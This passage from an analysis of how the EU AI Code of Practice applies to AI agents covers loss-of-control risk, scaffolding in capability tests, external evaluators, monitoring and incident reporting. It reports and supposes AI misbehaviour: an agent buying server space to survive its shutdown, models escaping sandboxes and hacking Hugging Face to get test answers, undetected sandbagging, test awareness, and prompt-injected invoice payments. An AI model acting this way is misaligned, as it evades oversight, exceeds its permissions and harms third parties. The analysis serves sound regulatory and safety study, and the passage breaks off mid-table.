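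Loss of control is the specified risk closest to autonomy. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines it as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including a model that deceives people, seeks power, resists new goals, does not share human intentions and values, reasons about itself, copies or improves itself, or builds or improves other AI unaided.

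Because of the word "reliably", this definition taken alone would cover any agent that sometimes ignores its instructions, which means every agent on the market. But the appendix treats loss of control as a systemic risk, so the three essential characteristics limit the definition, and recital (i) directs signatories to consider the probability and severity of harm in cases of doubt. The definition also concerns control over the model. If a customer cannot switch off a badly written loop, the product is faulty, but the developer has not necessarily lost control of the model.

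According to The Brussels Times, the Commission in July 2026 listed threats to fundamental rights alongside these four risks when it described the duties of systemic-risk providers. In the chapter, risks to fundamental rights are one of the five general types. A signatory must look for systemic risks of that type but may conclude that its model creates none.

For the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a provider worried about collusion between purchasing agents could set a limit on their observed behaviour, because there is no obvious scale for the ability to collude.

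### What listing a source does

A signatory has to consider a listed source when it identifies risks. It does not have to remove it. The provider of a model that books flights, runs code and works unsupervised for a day may find that all of this contributes to cyber risk, analyse that risk, and conclude that it is acceptable. It must add safety measures, or hold the model back, only if it cannot reach that conclusion or foresees that it soon won't be able to. (The chapter's cybersecurity measures for protecting the model itself follow separate rules.)

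Article 55(1)(b) of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". This gives some support to a stricter view, that a provider must reduce every source, including autonomy. But "their" refers to systemic risks, so autonomy counts as a source only where it leads to such a risk. Even then, a provider can mitigate it by monitoring what the model does with its tools, without taking the tools away.

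Providers also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, within the limits above. They must set these criteria in advance, which CSET considers a safeguard because it prevents a company from loosening its standards as a release date approaches. But a provider can still set lenient criteria for autonomous models from the start, if it can justify them to the AI Office.

The provider must still describe in the Model Report how it identified risks, so the AI Office can see whether it took tool use seriously. New tools can also mean that a model no longer counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one, a status that spares the provider from giving outside evaluators access to the model after release. A model loses this status if a known difference in its affordances could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

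### The third draft and the final text

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) noted that, as technology evolved, an additional set of measures might be necessary for some models, such as "certain models used in agentic AI systems". The final chapter has no such set. It mentions agents in its general lists of risk sources and in one suggested safety measure, on techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents.

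The draft only mentioned separate measures as a future possibility, so "retreat" would be too strong a word for this. The general lists may work better for agents in one respect, since every signatory must go through them and no one has to decide first whether a model counts as "used in agentic systems", a phrase that would now describe almost every leading model. Separate measures could have been more specific, though, for example about the permissions a provider should assume when it writes a scenario.

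The final text is also stricter about which risks a provider must identify. The draft's commitment covered only risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation", while the final one covers the systemic risks stemming from the model. However, the draft's preamble stated that gaps in the Code do not absolve providers from assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The final recitals omit this statement and instead call for a purposive reading in light of the rapid pace of AI development. The omission matters little, because Article 55 binds providers either way.

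### Why a wrong payment is usually not systemic

Suppose the invoice firm's agent runs on a systemic-risk model whose provider has signed the chapter, and the agent pays a forged invoice for 40,000 euros. If the provider includes wrong payments in its next risk identification, it can easily match them to a risk type, because the appendix gives economic security as an example. It will also find several sources of risk, since the model worked autonomously, had access to a payment service, lacked reliability, and had little human oversight.

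This risk lacks the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. A loss of 40,000 euros has no significant impact on the EU market. If the firm's payment limit caused the loss, the fault cannot spread across the value chain, because no other company uses that limit. The risk is also not specific to high-impact capabilities, because a weaker model would make such payments too, and probably more often. All the sources of systemic risk can therefore be present without any systemic risk, and this payment creates no duties for the provider under Article 55. The firm has to rely on the information it gets under Article 53, on its contract and on its own safeguards.

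A flaw in the model is a harder case. Suppose that agents on this model pay bills for 200,000 European businesses, and a criminal finds that hiding a certain sentence in an invoice makes the model request a payment to a new account. If 5% of the businesses lose 10,000 euros each before anyone can react, the losses total 100 million euros. This flaw does spread across the value chain, because every builder received it with the model. The impact on the market is at least arguable.

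It is doubtful whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, since the provider can point out that weaker models also obey hidden instructions. On the other hand, businesses only give bank account access to models good enough to be trusted with it, so the most capable models make losses on this scale possible. The definition allows for impact "due to their reach", but it lists reach separately from the link to high-impact capabilities, and reach alone does not replace that link. The provider's argument is probably stronger on the present text. Given recital (i), a careful provider would still document the scenario and explain why it falls short of the definition, because the harm would be severe and the AI Office may disagree.

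The criminal's side of the same fraud is easier to classify. If he uses an agent to find the sentence, write 200,000 convincing invoices and send them in one night, that is a cyber offence scenario, and the provider of the model behind the agent must assess cyber offence anyway.

The amount of money involved can also be a poor guide to the risk. Imagine that the invoice agent makes a wrong payment of 12 euros, and the firm finds in the logs that the model was buying server space, without instruction, to keep a copy of the agent running after the firm had scheduled it for shutdown. Although the payment is trivial, the behaviour belongs among the sources of loss of control, and if the firm tells the provider about it, the provider must take it into account the next time it identifies the model's risks.

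## Must a provider test its model as an agent?

A provider that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must test a systemic-risk model as an agent if people are likely to use it as one. The chapter does not state this duty directly. It follows from the rules on elicitation (bringing out a model's full abilities in a test), which require the provider to give the model scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use. Providers of models without systemic risk have no such duty. A systemic-risk provider that has not signed must still evaluate its model under Article 55, but it can try to persuade the Commission that a different kind of test is good enough.

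### What the tests have to include

Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires state-of-the-art evaluations for every systemic risk the provider has identified. The provider mostly chooses the methods. The measure's examples include question sets, benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming (testers play the attacker) and human uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps people with a task. A question set can show that a model knows how a piece of malware works, but only a task with tools can show whether the model can write the malware, run it, read the error message and try again.

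Open-ended testing is compulsory whatever else the provider chooses. Testers look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of the model's abilities. This suits agents because an agent can reach the expected result by an unexpected route. A test that checks only whether the invoice was paid would miss an uninstructed purchase of server space like the one in the previous section.

Appendix 3 requires results to be reproducible, free of errors in method, and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can support the last point by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Testers should get the model version with the fewest safety measures where appropriate. Under the appendix, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Testers also need engineers who can find bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Agent tests can have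 many such bugs. For example, if the test browser returns blank pages, the model will fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

This full standard applies to the complete risk assessment that a signatory carries out before release. Between complete assessments, lighter automated tests are enough. Appendix 3 covers only systemic risks, so it does not require the provider to measure how often the invoice agent pays the wrong amount.

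### The minimum scaffolding

Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that keeps the risks of under-elicitation and model deception low. Under-elicitation means that the test misses an ability the model has. Deception includes "sandbagging", where the model deliberately does badly. The appendix mentions scaffolding, tools, extra computing power during the test, fine-tuning and better prompts as ways to keep these risks low. It then sets two minimum standards, both of which the provider must meet.

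The misuse standard requires the provider's tests to get as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could, and the provider's own risk scenarios determine who those misusers are. In the hospital scenario from the previous section, the criminal had an open-source loop, a code editor, an internet connection and several days. Asking the model fifty questions in a chat window would not match what he could do with those resources. If he could also download the weights, he could fine-tune the model until it stopped refusing, so the provider would have to test a version without refusals.

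The appendix has no scale of attackers for this purpose. The chapter's glossary describes an attacker only for the purpose of protecting model weights from theft, as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to one million euros. A provider could borrow that description. Otherwise it might make its test too easy by choosing an unskilled attacker for its scenario, although it has to describe its risk modelling to the AI Office.

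The use standard requires the provider to match the "expected use context", for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. This context includes integrations planned or considered for the model. It also includes integrations already used with similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

| Integration | Must the provider match it? |
| --- | --- |
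| The provider's own coding agent, due out with the model | Yes, because the provider planned it |
| A customer's agent that the two companies discussed before release | Yes, because somebody considered it for this model |
| A popular open-source loop that people run on a comparable rival model | Yes, unless the provider can exclude that use |
| The invoice firm's agent, running on a similar model | Only if the provider knows about it |
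| A loop that somebody writes after release | No |

The provider only has to test the model with the same kind of scaffolding that agents use, but if agents commonly have a browser, an email account and a memory, a test without them would not be enough.

The condition that the provider must know about an integration could benefit providers that stay uninformed. Measure 3.1 limits this by requiring signatories to gather information on each risk through methods such as web searches and market analyses. A provider unaware of the most popular agent frameworks would have trouble showing that it had done this research.

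It is less clear when a provider can exclude a similar use. A provider that publishes its model's weights can exclude almost nothing. One that sells access through an API might point to its usage policy, but people can ignore a ban, so the argument would be stronger if the provider blocked the use technically.

The glossary defines "similar models" as models with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A model far ahead of all others has no similar model, so on a literal reading this part of the standard would not apply to the model that most needs testing. A provider would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the standards are only minimums and the glossary defines elicitation as measuring the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained". People who run agents on last year's model will probably switch to the new one as soon as they can.

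### How much scaffolding changes a score

The clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses, as scaffolding is called in benchmarking. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to condense a long conversation instead of cutting it off.

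| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The commonly quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in the Standard harness and the adapter respectively. At equal effort, the gap between the two ranges from about 36 to 80 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a misuser would save money by using the better scaffolding.

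OpenAI had run a similar comparison on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced one-sixth as many output tokens. The invoice firm's loop would have the same fault if it deleted the oldest text first.

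OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score, and it gives figures only for the two settings combined. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later published results for Astra that support the same conclusion.

The adapter score is more relevant for a signatory. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so both are part of the model's expected use. The Standard harness is meant to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

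Puzzle games do not test systemic risk, and scaffolding may matter much less, or more, for a cyber-attack. But a provider that tests for a dangerous ability in a plain agent loop could likewise find that the model falls well short of a risk tier it would reach with better scaffolding.

Such a test measures the combined performance of the model and the software around it, which is what matters in a risk assessment because the criminal in the hospital scenario uses both. ARC Prize also treats results from another harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners, as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Separating the two matters when ranking models or comparing them with people who played without a code interpreter.

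### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

Both companies have signed the full Code and publish system cards. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested the model in realistic browsing and office computer environments, looking for unauthorised transactions, lost data and attempts to get around controls. A separate set of agent tests scores the model's actions, including those taken through services that users have connected to ChatGPT.

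The scaffolding here is largely OpenAI's own, which fits the part of the use standard that covers planned integrations. OpenAI updated its coding agent, Codex, alongside Astra, so it clearly had that use in mind.

The card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions that an automated attacker wrote into outside content, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fraudster targeting the invoice firm would once have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of getting through, and would now need about 330. That is a large improvement, but a criminal could easily send 330 emails. The firm's own loop may also be more or less resistant than OpenAI's test set-up.

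Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports tests of the model as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in computer use. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Of the models it evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but also refused malicious requests least often. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Using such a variant comes close to what the misuse standard calls for, because a determined misuser would try to remove the refusals.

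Anthropic released its newer model on 9 November in two configurations with different safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

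Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. That weakens the good result, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and Anthropic concedes that it makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Both findings make it harder for the provider to show that it has kept the risk of deception low, as Appendix 3.2 requires, though neither shows that a model deliberately underperformed without being told to.

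One of the Mythos 5.2 tests, in which teams worked through scientific scenarios with the model's help, probably under-elicited the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, quotes the system card's account of the exercise. The teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use and not necessarily to the model. If Anthropic is right, the teams might have achieved more with tools that worked better. Appendix 3.4 requires engineering support to catch such problems.

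The Code requires Model Reports, not system cards. These reports must explain how the provider elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, such as an agent's step-by-step record. The AI Office can therefore check which scaffolding a provider used. Outsiders usually cannot, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises this limited disclosure for reducing public scrutiny of providers' safety practices.

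### Independent evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified outside evaluators, as well as the signatory, to test the model for each systemic risk. The rules on scaffolding apply to their tests too, because those tests also fall under Appendix 3. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, sound information security, and an agreement to keep commercial secrets if they see any. They must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through management. The definition of independence does not mention fees. A single paid contract probably does not make an evaluator dependent, but it would be hard to call an evaluator independent if most of its income came from one developer's contracts.

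The provider must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. Evaluators cannot veto a release. The Model Report must state whether and how their input affected the decision, and must include any of their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows.

Outside evaluators tested the recent releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also ran tests of hidden instructions with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks. OpenAI's card calls this a collaboration, so it is unclear whether Gray Swan counts as independent under the Code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names METR, a research organisation, as an outside tester of the model's ability to do AI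 research. Help Net Security lists AISI, METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators of Mythos 5.2.

External evaluators do not always test the version that customers get. According to thezvi, METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version errs on the safe side when measuring capabilities, but an early version may behave differently in other respects.

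In a more worrying case from April 2026, OpenAI reported that its own testing had confirmed GPT-5.5's final safeguards against serious cyber misuse, but AISI could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Appendix 3 covers the effectiveness of safeguards as well as raw ability, so a signatory that did not let its evaluators test the final configuration would arguably fall short of it.

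The duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. Under one, a provider can do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the evaluators' absence in its Model Report. This exception may apply often. AISI has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in November the two companies released new flagship models eight days apart. If an evaluator needs about four weeks for each model, it has to test them in parallel or decline one.

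The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or than one on the market before the chapter came out. Among other conditions, it must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. With agents, the comparison is easy to get wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's settings, and Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort in the Standard harness. Someone who put these figures side by side might take the models for equals, though Astra scores above 98% with the better context management. (The two figures also come from different sets of games.)

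People make the opposite mistake too. TNW criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which again came from different harnesses, and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. Since Measure 3.2 of the Code requires providers to run these benchmarks, a provider that claims the exception should run both models, each with the strongest scaffolding that suits it.

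### Scaffolding that strangers write later

A provider cannot test its model before release in an agent loop that nobody has built yet. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize in its ARC-AGI-3 competition to Tufa Labs for an agent built on a small open-source model. The agent treats every game as a programming problem. It loads the state of the game into Python variables, runs code, takes an action, checks the result and repeats. The model's developer could not have tested it in this loop, because Tufa Labs built the loop around the finished model. Someone unknown to the provider could use a similar method with a network scanner.

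Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes risk profiles stay relatively stable after release, and that this assumption is less reliable for agents.

The Code mainly addresses this problem by requiring a safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment. Suppose a provider will not release a model that can complete half of a set of simulated network intrusions, and its best loop completes 30%. If outsiders' loops raised its previous model's score by half, the provider should expect them to raise this one to 45%, just below the limit. If scaffolding had as large an effect as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games, the score would be about 86%. Nobody can know beforehand which estimate is closer, and the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

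The provider must also state in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Better scaffolding is an obvious condition to list. A provider that has published the weights needs a wider safety margin from the start, because it cannot restrict access if one of those conditions arises.

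## What must a provider do about agent risks after release?

A provider that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must keep checking that the risks of any systemic-risk model it offers are acceptable. It must monitor how people use the model, update its report to the AI Office after important changes, and report serious incidents within days. Providers that have not signed must still mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents under Article 55, but it sets no deadlines in days. These duties clearly apply to models on the market, but lawyers disagree about whether they also apply to models in internal testing, such as those behind a break-in at another company in July 2026.

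### The decision to go ahead

Under Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory uses criteria it set beforehand to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It may develop the model further, offer it on the market or use it only if they are. This also applies after release, so the signatory must act if the risks become unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will.

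The provider must then restrict, withdraw or recall the model as far as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk assessment. With agents, a restriction can be narrow. For example, if criminals are using a model's hosted code execution to attack networks, the provider might switch off that tool and leave the rest of the service running.

### Safeguards, and what exists for interacting agents

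Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them, for instance by fine-tuning the model. Its eight examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted customers first, then to more as monitoring shows that this is safe. Another is offering tools that help others reduce the risk. The invoice firm, for example, might get a program that flags hidden instructions in emails.

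None of the eight is compulsory. But under the chapter's recitals, signatories are expected to adopt at least the state of the art in many cases, so a provider could not easily justify a weak safeguard when its competitors use a much better one.

One example specific to agents is techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. When the invoice agent gets an email from a supplier's agent, it would help to know that an agent wrote the email, which model that agent runs on, and whom it works for.

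Parts of this already exist. Many developers support protocols that connect models to tools, as the section on published documents described, but connecting an agent to a payment service is a different task from proving to a stranger whose agent it is. Agents can also state what they are. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents between May and July. Some tried to get around their own restrictions. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The labels helped the researchers trace the edits afterwards, but they did not stop the agents, and an agent could just as easily have given a false name.

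EU law does not yet fill this gap. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, points out in *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) that the EU's digital identity rules are built around people and organisations. It calls for cryptographic identities for agents and secure protocols for their dealings with people. A model provider can't build this alone, because the invoice firm benefits only if its suppliers' agents also carry such identities. Even then, an agent that has escaped its controls might not use its identity.

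### Monitoring the model in use

Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring from the day the provider places the model on the market until it retires the model. The provider gathers information about what the model can do, tends to do and has access to, and about its effects, in order to notice when a risk might no longer be acceptable.

Signatories must consider the eleven methods the measure suggests, but need not use all of them. The methods include analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, searching software repositories and public forums, collecting user feedback, and monitoring model reasoning that outsiders cannot see. Checking an agent's requests one at a time is often not enough. A criminal's agent may send a hundred requests that each look like ordinary programming, and only the sequence reveals an attack on a hospital.

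A signatory must monitor its model inside its own AI systems. This duty covers a coding agent it sells and, if the model is on the market, also seems to cover an agent that only its staff use. In these systems, the signatory can see which tools the agent called, which permissions it requested and when a user stopped it.

The provider sees much less of the invoice agent, because it is the firm's software that records whether the clerk approved a payment and whether the money left the account. The Code calls for "appropriate" monitoring but gives the provider no right to look inside a customer's product, so monitoring is probably weakest for agents that other companies build.

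Outside evaluators can make up for some of this by trying scaffolding that the provider did not think of. Unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, the provider must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

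### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. The examples that matter most for agents are:

- **Additional tools.** The provider gives the model a browser or lets it run code.
- **More inference compute,** meaning computing power while the model runs. The provider lets the model reason for ten hours on a task instead of one.
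- **Changed integration.** Customers who used the model for chat start giving it access to bank accounts.
- **Incidents.** A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one, even if the similar one belongs to a competitor.

If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. If customers change how they use the model, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both after it learns of the change.

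Providers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month. Six months is a long time for agents, because their builders can change tools and permissions within hours. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in their actions.

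### A worked case: adding computer use

Suppose a signatory released a model in January that could request function calls but had no hosted tools. In June the signatory wants to add computer use.

The provider should start with its January tests. If it planned computer use then, or knew that people were using similar models this way, it should already have tested the model with an equivalent tool. The new feature may then add little to the risk already assessed, and the provider could reasonably conclude that its earlier reasons still hold. It would also have to consider reach, since a hosted tool is available to customers who could not have built one themselves.

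Now suppose that the provider tested the model only with text-based tools. The new tool gives the model an affordance that the January assessment did not cover, so the provider needs to identify and analyse the risks again. Suppose also that it uses the same limit and safety margin as in the previous section's example, where the model scored 45% on simulated network intrusions with the margin included, just below the 50% limit. With computer use, the score rises to 54%, which is over the limit.

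The provider can drop the feature or add safeguards. It might offer computer use only to vetted customers at first, block certain sites, and stop a session when a monitoring program detects signs of an intrusion. It must test how well these safeguards withstand attack, then decide again whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the provider completes the updated report, adds a log of what changed and why, and launches the feature.

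The AI Office may see the report only after the launch, because a signatory has five business days from confirming an update to give the Office access. A provider that confirms an update on a Friday and launches on Monday could send the report the following Friday. The Code also does not require the AI Office's approval.

If a customer instead connects its own computer-use program to the January model, the provider has changed nothing and does not have to assess anything beforehand. It has to react only if it knows that such use has become common or risky enough to undermine its reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable.

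### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes, requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Commitment 9 of the Code turns "undue delay" into deadlines for an initial report:

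| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline | Example with an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An agent wipes the control software of a power grid |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | An agent breaks into another company's servers |
| Death of a person | 10 days | An agent sets a hospital pump to a fatal dose |
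| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days | A hiring agent rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin |

These are calendar days, since the Code uses the term "business days" where those apply. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Indirect involvement also counts, so a provider cannot leave out an incident just because another company wrote the agent's loop.

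The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, and what the provider has done or recommends. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days after that and must include a root cause analysis. For an agent, that means tracing which input led to which function call, and the builder may hold much of the evidence. The provider can record that information is missing, and the chapter's recitals anticipate agreements with builders to share it.

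The severity threshold for reporting is less clear. DLA Piper (2025) quotes Article 3(49) of the Act, which defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all. Cybersecurity breaches are not on the list. Since the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, a provider could argue that it only has to report a cybersecurity breach that also caused one of the listed harms. That would leave the five-day category with little purpose and would be hard to reconcile with the provider's own commitment as a signatory.

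Builders are often the first to notice an incident. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make it easier for builders, users and others to report incidents, to the signatory or to the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". Signatories must also check other sources, such as media and police reports, social media and incident databases. They do not have to set up a hotline, and the invoice firm has no general duty under the Act to use one. If the firm's agent pays a forged invoice for 40,000 euros, the model provider may never find out. It is also doubtful that a loss of that size counts as "serious harm to property", particularly as signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of controlling systemic risk.

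### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a closed environment. Agents built on the models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that nobody seems to have expressly told them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in it on 21 July.

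Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, concludes that providers' duties may not apply to an unreleased model, even one that carries systemic risk, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research models not yet on the market. MLex (2026) describes a further exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, which does not cover testing in the real world. It is unclear how the Act treats a model that escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems, since the escape is not a planned real-world test.

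The Commission takes a broader view. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, has said the rules cover the life cycle of models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market. The same article reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable to such tests, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

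The official's argument has weak support in the text, because Chapter V depends on placing a model on the market, and breaking into a server does not put the model up for sale or use. Earlier duties are better supported by the Act's power to require a provider to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before training ends, and by signatories' commitment to track and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which in the Code includes development before release. But the Code cannot widen the Act, so a signatory that kept quiet about a model it never intended to release would arguably have breached its commitment but not the law.

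In this case the answer may depend on which model was involved. Arnold and Llerena identify GPT-5.6 Sol and "a powerful, unreleased model", which suggests that Sol was already out, although MLex refers to unreleased models in general. If Sol was on the EU market, the research exclusion no longer covered it. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test, but under the Code a version with fewer safeguards is still the same model. OpenAI would then have had to report the incident, and could hardly have described Sol's part without mentioning the other model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It is much less clear that a provider would have to report a break-in by an unreleased model alone.

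The five-day deadline for an initial report fits best, because the incident was a cyberattack. The two-day deadline would require serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which nobody seems to have alleged. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so its initial report was due by 26 July at the latest. If the breach counted only as serious harm to property, OpenAI would have had until 5 August.

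OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but the date and content of any formal report are not public. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them directly of their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's briefing may not have contained everything that an initial report requires. In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when.

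He was answering questions about the German wiki, so ABC Color's article could suggest that the report concerned the wiki. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but not of the wiki incident. It also reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third case, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which the vague definition allows. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, but it had not found a breach of the Act when Hardwareluxx reported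 on the requests in October.

Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports. The Code's reporting deadlines start only when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so a company that never checks its test logs may never have to report anything.

Even so, the Code goes further than comparable American laws. Arnold and Llerena write that incident laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Three of the laws' four incident categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires, among other things, that the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Code's five-day category has no such conditions. However, if OpenAI had stopped the agents just before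 they reached Hugging Face, the incident would probably have counted only as a near miss. Signatories must consider near misses in their risk assessments, and sometimes in an updated Model Report, but need not report them separately.

### When the weights are public

Most of these duties assume that the provider still controls the model, which is true when it serves the model through an API but not when anyone can download the weights. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

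| Task | Model served through an API | Model with public weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
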